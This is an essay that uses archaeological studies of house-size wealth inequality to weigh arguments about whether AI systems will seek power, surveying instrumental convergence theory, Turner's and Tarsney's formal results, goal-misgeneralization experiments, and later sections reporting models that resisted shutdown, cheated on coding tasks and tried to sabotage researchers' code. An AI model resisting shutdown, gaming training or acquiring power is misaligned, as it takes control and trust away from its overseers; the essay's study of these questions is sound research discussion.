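Kohler, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Greater Post-Neolithic Wealth Disparities in Eurasia than in North and Mesoamerica*, used house sizes to estimate Gini coefficients of wealth at just over 60 sites. According to Washington State University's account, *The roots of inequality* (2017), the median Gini was 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for horticulturalists and 0.35 for larger-scale farmers. Inequality then kept rising in Eurasia but levelled off in the Americas. Kohler and colleagues suggested that the difference began with large domestic animals, which the Americas mostly lacked. A family with oxen could plough far more land than one with hoes, and some of its neighbours ended up without land.

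Eight years later, a larger team published several studies in the journal *PNAS* based on a new database. The main one, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025), covers 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites. The team dated each site relative to when farming became common in its area, so that they could compare regions that took up farming thousands of years apart.

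| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

The main increase therefore came more than a thousand years after farming began. However, the rows cover different mixes of places, so part of the change from row to row could reflect where archaeologists have dug. Nearly a third of the sites in the third row are in central Mexico, two thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain, and half of those in the fifth are in western Asia or Cyprus.

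Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, looked more closely at the first 2,000 years and compared sites within each region before and after farming began. They found weak signs that wealth inequality rose after people began to grow crops, and none that it rose after they began to keep animals or use them for ploughing. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. Some regions had so few sites that the study could have missed a real increase, but in western Asia the estimated change was fairly precise and close to zero.

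Two conditions are associated with higher inequality in most parts of the world. One is a hierarchy of settlements, with villages around a town and perhaps towns around a city. Sites outside any hierarchy had an average Gini of about 0.25, whether or not their people farmed. Within hierarchies, the Gini was roughly 0.10 higher for sites at the top than for those at the bottom. Kohler and colleagues think that some households in the larger places were better able to profit from trade, tribute and political influence, and that moving there broke the face-to-face ties that had kept neighbours equal.

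The other condition is scarce land. Where land is plentiful, a family's labour limits how much it can farm, and anyone who wants labourers has to attract people who could clear their own fields. Once oxen, irrigation or a growing population make land scarce, its owners can live partly off other people's work and leave the land to their children. *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports an average Gini of 0.239 at 734 sites where labour was scarce and 0.394 at 442 sites where land was scarce. The lower figure agrees well with the low inequality among living horticulturalists, who also have land to spare.

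Technology had less consistent effects. Horse riding was associated with higher inequality, but iron smelting was associated with lower inequality, perhaps because iron was cheap enough to give ordinary farmers better tools, or to arm so many of them that rulers had to bargain. In several regions, including Europe and western Asia, places with scarce land were less unequal when people governed themselves collectively, though this was not true in Mesoamerica. Feinman (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, also treats governance as a key reason why some societies that could have become very unequal did not. The conditions that Kohler and colleagues measured, along with lasting differences between regions, account for about a third of the variation in inequality between sites.

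### Unequal foragers and equal farmers

Some societies became unequal without farming. The 2025 sample includes 16 settlements of people who fished, hunted and gathered on the Northwest Coast of North America between 1000 BC and AD 910. The settlements' Ginis reached 0.38, about the average for places that had farmed for more than 4,500 years. The people there lived largely on stored salmon, and Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues point out that a rich fishing site is much like land if a family can defend it and pass it on. Kohler and colleagues mention even higher Ginis at fortified forager sites in western Siberia from the end of the seventh millennium BC.

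At Sungir in Russia, more than 30,000 years ago, mourners buried a man and two children with thousands of beads carved from mammoth ivory. The beads took an enormous amount of work and provided no food, and the children are unlikely to have earned them, so some families might have inherited rank. But *Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (2017) cautions that burial goods are not clearly connected with households, and a whole band may have contributed to a funeral out of grief or fear. The graves do show that people put great labor into objects for display long before they had barns.

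Some farming societies also stayed fairly equal for a very long time. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* reports an average Gini of 0.210 for the earlier sites in and around modern Hungary and 0.202 for the later ones, though the record has a gap of nearly two thousand years in the middle. At Çatalhöyük, a large early farming settlement in Turkey, *But some were more equal than others* found no evidence of lasting economic or social inequality. It left size out of its comparison of houses because size seemed to have little to do with a household's position there. In the American Southwest, Kohler identified four periods of growing inequality among the ancient Pueblo people, each of which ended in violence and greater equality.

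### What the late rise implies about motives

For more than a thousand years after farming began, most settlements were about as equal as forager camps, and small independent ones stayed that way for much longer. This is evidence against a strong, fixed drive for material wealth, because if people had one, we would expect some of them to start getting rich within a few generations of having grain and herds to keep.

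This is evidence against such a drive, but weaker than it first seems. The earliest crops may have yielded little more than wild food did, leaving almost nothing to accumulate. Customs like those that restrain successful !Kung hunters may have survived into village life. If everybody had the drive and enough land to act on it, they might all have accumulated wealth at about the same rate, which would not raise the Gini coefficient.

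The delay also does not support the idea that people acquire a love of wealth during their lives. If they did, the delay should have lasted perhaps a generation or two, while children grew up among storable goods, but it lasted 1,500 years, or about 75 generations. The slow change was more likely in people's circumstances, such as how much land was left.

Kohler and colleagues infer that, 1,500 to 3,000 years after farming began, material wealth became the best way for many successful households to increase their reproductive success. They date "our pronounced tendency as a species toward accumulation" to this period. This is a reasonable description of what people did, but we can't conclude from it that their desires changed too. When land becomes scarce and heritable, families can accumulate more without wanting wealth any more than their ancestors did.

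The late rise fits the calculation explanation well, since people began to accumulate where doing so benefited them, but it fits an old drive for rank equally well. *Competition for Cooperation* reports that in one group of egalitarian foragers, people chosen by more campmates to receive gifts had better health and more children. If that was also true of ancestral foragers, selection could have favoured a desire for other people's regard long before there was property. Wealth would then have been a new way to gain that regard.

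New Guinea shows how rank can come before differences in wealth. Kerig and colleagues describe horticulturalists there who left their fields fallow for more than about ten years at a time. Their leading men, whom anthropologists call great men, gained prestige from hunting, ritual and above all war, and were no richer than anyone else. Where people gardened more intensively, the leaders were instead big men, who gained prestige by gathering pigs and shell valuables and giving them away. A big man kept very little, and his house was not noticeably larger than his neighbours', so an archaeologist measuring floor areas would find no trace of the wealth he had gathered.

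A man who wanted pigs for their meat would not behave like this. But gifts also create debts, and a big man may have been saving his wealth as favours owed to him, as Ortman and colleagues think many rich households did. The potlatches of the Northwest Coast, feasts at which the hosts gave away large amounts of goods, can be interpreted in the same two ways.

To tell the explanations apart, we would need to observe people for whom storing wealth is already useful but does not yet earn respect, perhaps because stores are hidden or because neighbours despise anyone who keeps too much. If people accumulate wealth because it is useful, they should build up large stores anyway. If they do it for rank, they should store only what their families need until larger stores bring prestige, and meanwhile put their remaining effort into whatever their neighbours admire.

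Archaeologists could roughly test this by checking whether hidden grain pits or visible luxuries became unequal first after farming began. Bogaard and colleagues found that storage, like house size, was more unequal where land was scarce, but they have storage measurements for far fewer sites. Even a clear result would not show whether people wanted rank for its own sake.

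## The argument over what human drives imply for AI power-seeking

There is little evidence from foragers and early farmers that humans inherited a strong drive for wealth, and somewhat more that they inherited one for status. Writers on AI have mostly assumed that humans inherited a desire for dominance. Some infer that machines will lack this desire because they did not evolve. Others reply that a capable machine will seek power whatever its history, because power is useful.

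### The objection from natural selection

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that fears of a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Human intelligence happens to come from natural selection, which is a competition, so in human brains reasoning is "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Engineers could build the reasoning without those goals.

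The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors win dominance, so people tend to assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. Zador and LeCun suggest that we would be less likely to assume this if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, though males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

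Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, and both need food, water and safety. If dominance helped elephants get whatever they wanted, we would expect females to fight for it too. The difference between the sexes suggests that males fight to compete for mates in particular.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich describe what optimists conclude from this. The two philosophers point out that intelligent aliens would probably have evolved, so we would have some reason to expect them to be selfish and hungry for power. We would have no such reason with machines that people had designed.

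In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry adds that evolved goals are unusually persistent. For example, a person wants to stay alive in every situation. A chess program has the goal of winning only in a loose sense, and only in the current game, so it won't resist someone who switches it off just before checkmate. He thinks designers should give AI systems similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions.

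People who fear AI accept much of this. Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, warning against the same mistake that Pinker describes. Yudkowsky gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

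The objection overlooks some ways human motives could reach a machine without natural selection. Bostrom notes that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Language models learn from human writing, and Boudry concedes that they can imitate the lying and manipulation in it. He considers this role-play, with no lasting aim behind it. But a system that plays a power-hungry character while it has access to someone's bank account could do as much harm as one that really wanted the money, and Boudry himself advises against giving today's systems such access.

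### Seeking power without a drive for it

The main reply to the objection predates most statements of it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still behave dangerously. He writes that a robot built only to play chess will, unless its designers take special precautions, resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety.

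In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he explains some of the reasoning. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Copies of itself in many places would protect it against the loss of any one.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. In the terms used here, they are instrumental goals. The robot would want money because it expected money to improve its chess. Bostrom adds that greater intelligence makes such behaviour more likely, because a more intelligent agent is better at recognising what would help it.

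*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a public exchange about Zador and LeCun's article. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. He said, in a passage that Parlons Futur reprints, that this requires "no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

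Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligent AI to want to survive even if it has no survival instinct, because its other goals would probably go unachieved if it didn't survive. They also expect it to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might take resources the first could use or even destroy it.

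Boudry's chess program is weak evidence against this. The program considers only moves on the board. It has no information about its power supply and no way to protect it, so it would not resist being unplugged, however strongly it pursued winning. A system that can read its operators' e-mails and copy files to other computers has more ways to avoid being shut down.

His proposal to limit the goal is a better answer. If a system's goal covers a task only while the system is running, switching it off doesn't set back that goal. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument, since he claims only that the tendencies appear unless someone counteracts them. The remaining disagreement is whether designers will manage to build systems with such limited goals.

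### Whether human drives support the reply

Omohundro and Russell reason from what a goal requires, but human drives might seem to provide further evidence for their conclusion. Evolution apparently gave people a desire for power because power was useful, so perhaps other processes that produce capable agents will do the same. The argument has four premises:

1. People have inherited drives for status, wealth or power.
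2. Selection favoured these drives because status, wealth and power were useful to human ancestors.
3. What was useful to human ancestors is useful for almost any goal.
4. Agents come to seek what is useful for their goals.

If all four were true, we should expect AI systems with almost any goal to seek status, wealth or power.

The first premise is doubtful for wealth, because people's pursuit of it varies so much with conditions, as the Hadza and the early farmers showed. The premise is more plausible for status, but respect is probably the least useful of the three to a machine. Resources would help an AI system achieve many more goals than respect would, and people seem to accumulate resources mainly where doing so benefits them.

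The second premise is incomplete. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, selection favors a built-in desire for a benefit only when individuals fail to foresee that benefit. A drive for status would therefore be evidence both that status was useful and that our ancestors misjudged how useful it was.

The third premise is false as a general claim. Selection favours whatever helps an individual leave more descendants than its rivals, and much of that has no other use. A peacock's tail attracts peahens but would not help anyone calculate the digits of pi or cure a disease. Some of the value of high rank may likewise be only reproductive. In Cole and colleagues' model, fathers accumulate wealth to win better matches for their sons, a motive that would not apply to a machine with no sons.

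Other things that helped our ancestors, such as tools, allies and knowledge of the surrounding country, are useful for many purposes. But we know this by thinking about what people can do with them. We can't infer it from the fact that selection favoured a desire for them, because selection can also favour a desire for things that are useful only for reproduction.

We can't count each person who wants status as separate evidence, because all people inherited their drives from common ancestors. Other social animals also compete for rank, which shows that rank can help reproduction in many environments. But Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of final goals as well as situations, and evolution selected drives for their effect on reproduction across an enormous number of situations.

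Boudry's essay quotes Pinker's joke that women are a highly advanced intelligence that didn't evolve into a ruthless conquistador. The joke is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence inevitably leads to conquest, but it is weaker against the claim that agents protect whatever helps them reach their goals. Boudry admits in a note that women also protect their own lives and resist attempts to change what they want. Anderson and colleagues' review also found few consistent differences between men and women in the desire for status.

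People who raise money only as a means, like the scientists and missionaries mentioned at the start, are better evidence for instrumental convergence than people with a drive for wealth. But they are all human, and humans also share many final goals, including safety and the welfare of their children.

The fourth premise combines two different processes. Over many generations, selection can make something useful rewarding to creatures that don't understand its use. A planner can instead pursue something useful immediately because it foresees what that thing leads to. An AI system could do this without any history of natural selection, so lacking inherited drives is not enough to make it safe.

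### When an agent would give up a mere means

The distinction also gives some grounds for optimism. The man in the earlier example, who inherited a liking for rank, keeps competing after he learns that rank no longer brings him much, whereas a planner that valued rank only for its effects would stop. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to protect its final goals but to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more.

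He also describes situations in which an intelligent agent would not pursue the usual means. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own. One that lacks the technology to exploit new resources efficiently may use up more than it gains, and one that starts late may find that competitors already own everything within reach.

But a modest goal does not guarantee that the agent will stop. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it may keep checking and gather more resources to check with.

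Suppose a correct set of paperclips is worth 1 to the AI, and it estimates a 1% chance of a mistake. Each check, with any repairs, halves that chance. The first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth 0.000625. If the AI loses 0.001 in value by running each check, it stops after three, but if it loses nothing, it never stops.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore doesn't require the AI to be greedy, but it does require that the AI gain more than it loses by continuing. The loss could be money, energy or, if the AI cares about people, harm to them. LeCun's coffee robot is safe after the delivery only if it doesn't mind a small remaining doubt about whether the coffee arrived, or cares more about something else.

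Operators would have to handle a robot's resistance to shutdown differently depending on whether it is a means to another goal or a drive in itself. If the robot resists only because the coffee would then not arrive, they could promise that another robot will bring it, and the resistance should end if the robot believes them. A robot with a drive to stay switched on would resist anyway, so they would have to change the robot itself.

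Good behaviour that is only a means to some other goal is just as easy to lose. Bostrom warns that an AI might cooperate with people while this serves its goal, then turn on them once it expects to achieve more that way. A real concern for human welfare would be safer, and a real drive for power more dangerous, because neither would depend on being useful for something else.

### Turner and colleagues' theorems

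The 2019 exchange didn't settle when power is useful. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* often sided with Russell but complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air", because nobody had recognised how the claim depends on the agent's environment. In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues published a mathematical treatment, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a simplified account of their results before criticising them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

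Their model contains a finite number of states, such as positions in a building. The agent moves between them and receives a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for every step of delay. Someone who doesn't know what the agent finds rewarding can still ask how well it could do from a given state, on average over the rewards it might have. Turner and colleagues call this the power of the state:

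power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from this state − reward in this state)

The definition of power subtracts the reward in the present state because power should measure only what the agent can still bring about. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a room with two positions, where it can stay still or move back and forth. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order, and all six orders are equally likely. A robot that has shut down gets the same reward forever, so the power of that state is the average reward, 2. A robot in the room can settle in the better of the two positions, so its power is about 2.67. In four of the six orders the highest reward is in the room, and a patient robot that maximizes its reward will go there. If the room had ten positions,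 it would contain the highest reward in ten cases out of eleven.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, after relabelling some states. Then, of all the ways to swap the rewards among states, at least as many give the first state more power than the second as give it less. Under a further condition, moving towards the state with more options is also at least as likely to be the best choice as moving towards the other. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding it.

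They also conjectured that an agent that cares enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but the theorems don't establish this. In the example, the robot avoids shutdown without taking anything from anyone.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad mainly objects that people who rely on instrumental convergence move between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third claim, that they will pursue it far enough to take control from humanity permanently.

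He uses himself as an example of the first gap. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because it cares only about chess. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems will have other concerns strong enough to restrain them.

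Thorstad thinks modern systems are much less single-minded than the examples suggest. Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the moral objection. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with the power to act, since people also describe good conduct more reliably than they practise it.

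He then criticizes the counting of rewards. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is at least as likely to be the best choice as staying in the real world. Designers could then remove the danger just by offering Dreamland to their systems.

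An obvious answer is that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer matters. An agent with goals in the outside world would still have a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, since it could achieve little from either. But this reason depends on what the agent wants, and the theorems were supposed to work without that information.

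Thorstad also asks why it should matter what an agent would do if someone rearranged its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to arrange his values that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have criminal values. The proportion of possible goals that favour power is a good guide to how likely agents are to seek it only if agents are about equally likely to end up with each possible goal.

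### Ranking power without knowing the goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent whose goals we don't know. His agent maximizes expected utility and makes a series of choices that leads to one of several final outcomes. He drops the assumption that it collects a reward at each step. The agent's utilities are random, so each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes most, but it must prefer some outcomes to others.

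At any point in the series, each strategy available to the agent produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. Tarsney treats power as the width of the range of these lotteries, and considers four ways one position's range could be wider than another's.

| The stronger position | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| Offers every lottery that the weaker one offers, and others besides | More likely than not to choose the stronger |
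| Extends the weaker one's range in every direction | Practically certain to choose the stronger |
| Offers every lottery that the weaker one offers and others besides, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose the stronger |
| Extends the weaker one's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not to choose the stronger |

Survival often fits the first row. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. A surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also fits the first row, because the agent can always ignore it. Money or computing power might fit the second row if they helped with every possible goal, but Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

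An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.6 in its current position and 0.9 in a more powerful one, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. Trying has the higher expected utility if the chance of failure is less than one third.

Real choices seldom fit the table, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a case with four possible outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth.

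An agent that wants to avoid one outcome, rating it terrible (0) and the others excellent (1), gets 1 from the first position and about 0.83 from the second. An agent that wants to achieve one outcome, rating it excellent and the others terrible, gets about 0.33 from the first position and 0.5 from the second. For the purpose of predicting behaviour, we can't say which position is more powerful until we know which kind of agent is more common.

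The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney describes could do better than that, whatever it wanted, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. His result is therefore most informative about an AI system with a real chance of controlling everything. It is much less informative about a world where even the strongest agents have rivals, and where trying to gain power is risky and rules out a quiet life. People have nearly always lived in that kind of world, so we can learn little from human history about an agent that could control everything.

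Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and they would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. Thorstad reports a related argument by Gallow, that an AI system that wanted to keep its options open might have a reason not to disempower people, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

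Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. An agent could also dislike seeking power for its own sake, and designers will presumably try to produce that dislike. He and Thorstad both leave open how training shapes a system's goals, and much of the remaining dispute depends on that question.

### Evolution as an analogy for training

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI systems built by present methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or control. Their book uses human evolution as an example. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can similarly reward an AI system for being helpful and get one that wants something else that happened to accompany helpfulness during training.

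Pinker and these authors use the same history for different purposes. He argues that AI systems need not have human goals, and they argue that AI systems need not have the goals their makers intended. Both could be right, and the result would be a capable agent with unfamiliar goals, the kind Omohundro and Tarsney discuss.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied evolution to AI more literally in 2023. He argued that competition between companies will subject AI systems to natural selection, because the systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expects this to favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are only a minimal definition of natural selection, and AI development meets them in an unusual way. Engineers make large, deliberate changes with some idea of their effects, and borrow improvements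 from unrelated systems.

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they can choose the docile ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry's essay mentions an extreme version that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined, a closed-off factory in which millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce.

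Some of these differences also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy. Developers can notice that a system is pursuing the wrong thing and retrain it, whereas natural selection had no plan that contraception could upset and no way to detect or correct the problem. Training also acts more directly than selection. Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that selection can't adjust what a living person does. Each step of training, however, changes the system that produced the behaviour.

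But training usually stops or slows once people start using a system, and the system may then meet situations unlike any it was trained on, much like a person with inherited tastes in a modern supermarket. Developers also reward behaviour, and they can't directly see what motivates it. A breeder who keeps only the dogs that don't bite can be fairly confident of getting gentle dogs, because a dog doesn't know it is being tested. But an AI system that understood its training could behave well to protect some other goal.

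The human example is also less discouraging than the case of sweeteners suggests. Selection gave most parents a love of their children that lasts even when it no longer gives them more descendants. If developers managed to give AI systems an equally durable concern for people, it wouldn't matter much that the systems didn't care about the training reward itself. But one species is too small a sample to show how often such a process produces a goal worth having.

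Training might even create drives for power. Suppose that gaining access to more files or computing power regularly came before reward in training, and that the system was poor at predicting when this access would help. Training could then make the access rewarding in itself, for much the same reason that selection might have made rank rewarding to our ancestors. The system would have a drive without having evolved, and it would keep seeking access even after that stopped being useful.

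## Tests of whether trained AI systems turn means into ends

At least one trained AI system kept collecting keys after they stopped being useful, though only in a video game.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on mazes that contain keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

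The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so each key let the agent open one more chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys brought no reward, and the delay slightly reduced the value of the last chest because later rewards counted for less. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in the top right corner, which was only a display of the keys it already held.

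Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in new surroundings. It can lose its skill and get stuck, or keep its skill but use it to pursue something other than the reward. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization. Because the agent still found its way around unfamiliar mazes, they say it had learned a simple goal: to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests and were associated with reward throughout training. They compare this to the way people care about food and love rather than how many descendants they have.

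They also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward or as a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They applied this test only to artificial paths on a small grid, not to the agent that collected keys.

I think "goal" overstates what this agent learned. It had no memory and chose each move from the current picture on the screen. A rule such as "go to the nearest key" would have worked well in training and could produce much the same behaviour in the test. The agent also had no chance during training to find surplus keys less rewarding than expected, and a cached value falls only after such experiences. This makes the agent unlike Allport's miser, who had years to notice that he was no longer poor.

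### How much contrary experience prevents the mistake

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests. In another game, a mouse had to learn to look for cheese instead of the dish it usually lay on, and it was enough to separate the two in 1% of the training mazes.

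Including a small share of mazes with surplus keys in training may not be enough to correct the mistake, because the mistake lowers the average reward so little. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that did perfectly in all the other mazes and earned nothing in these would be only 0.01 below the best possible average. Training that stops when an agent gets that close can leave the mistake in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this.

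They also tried methods that estimate the agent's regret in each maze, which is the best possible reward minus the reward it earned, and train it more often on mazes where its regret is high. The most flexible method worked well even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes had surplus keys, if the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly. When the method estimated that reward from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the mazes with surplus keys, so the agent rarely did well there by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

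Experience with useless keys can therefore stop an agent from learning to collect them. But these agents had that experience throughout training, so the experiments don't show how easily it would change an agent that had already learned to collect every key. That case would be a closer parallel to functional autonomy.

### Four causes of the same behaviour

Language models allow a better test in one respect, because researchers can tell them that something has become useless. But they also learn from human writing and follow instructions, and either could be another reason they seek power or resist shutdown.

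| Cause | Example | What should end the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | A user told the model to finish a task at any cost | Telling it clearly that something else matters more |
| Imitating human text | The model continues a story about a machine fighting for its life | Presenting the same choice without the story |
| Calculating usefulness | The model expects to fail at its task if it is off | Making the power useless for the task, and making sure the model knows |
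| Pursuing a learned end | Training has made access or survival rewarding in itself | None of these changes, though further training might |

Several of these can act together. For example, a model may get its goal from an instruction and then calculate that staying on would help it reach that goal.

### What models write about power

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark has 76 tasks in six groups, including evading shutdown, hacking and self-replication. The model being tested writes a response, and a second model judges whether the response shows the behaviour.

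Some of the tasks come close to instructing the model to use tricks. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and calls for steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Another includes a warning that the model's boss may replace it and cares only about results. A model that proposes a trick may be following the prompt or continuing a familiar kind of story.

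Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check, such as maths and coding problems.

| Stage of training | Responses judged to show instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example responses | 25% |
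| After learning which of two responses is better | 38% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| After 800 steps | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The peak at 200 steps may be partly chance. The rate was 34% shortly before it and 38% shortly after, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at the peak. The overall fall is more convincing. Between the first and last rows, the behaviour stopped on 13 tasks and started on 3. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22%.

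However, Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If the later versions reasoned longer before answering, the judge may have seen less of their proposed actions.

The results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. But they hardly test whether means can become ends, because solving a maths problem seldom requires money, access or influence, so the training gave the model little reason to value them.

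*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures how much a model's responses depend on its instructions by giving it the same prompts with two different closing instructions. One tells the model to protect its ability to act, and the other tells it to be open and accept being overridden. A large difference between the responses would be hard to explain by a strong learned end alone.

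In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating, a means that training did reward. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage the researchers' code.

This may not be a case of a means turning into an end. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. This permission should have made less difference if repeated success at cheating had created a desire for control. The model may instead have learned to imitate the sort of character who breaks rules.

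### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

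The models had an obvious reason to resist shutdown, because the researchers had told them to solve the problems. Schlatter and colleagues therefore added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports that resistance then fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over any other.

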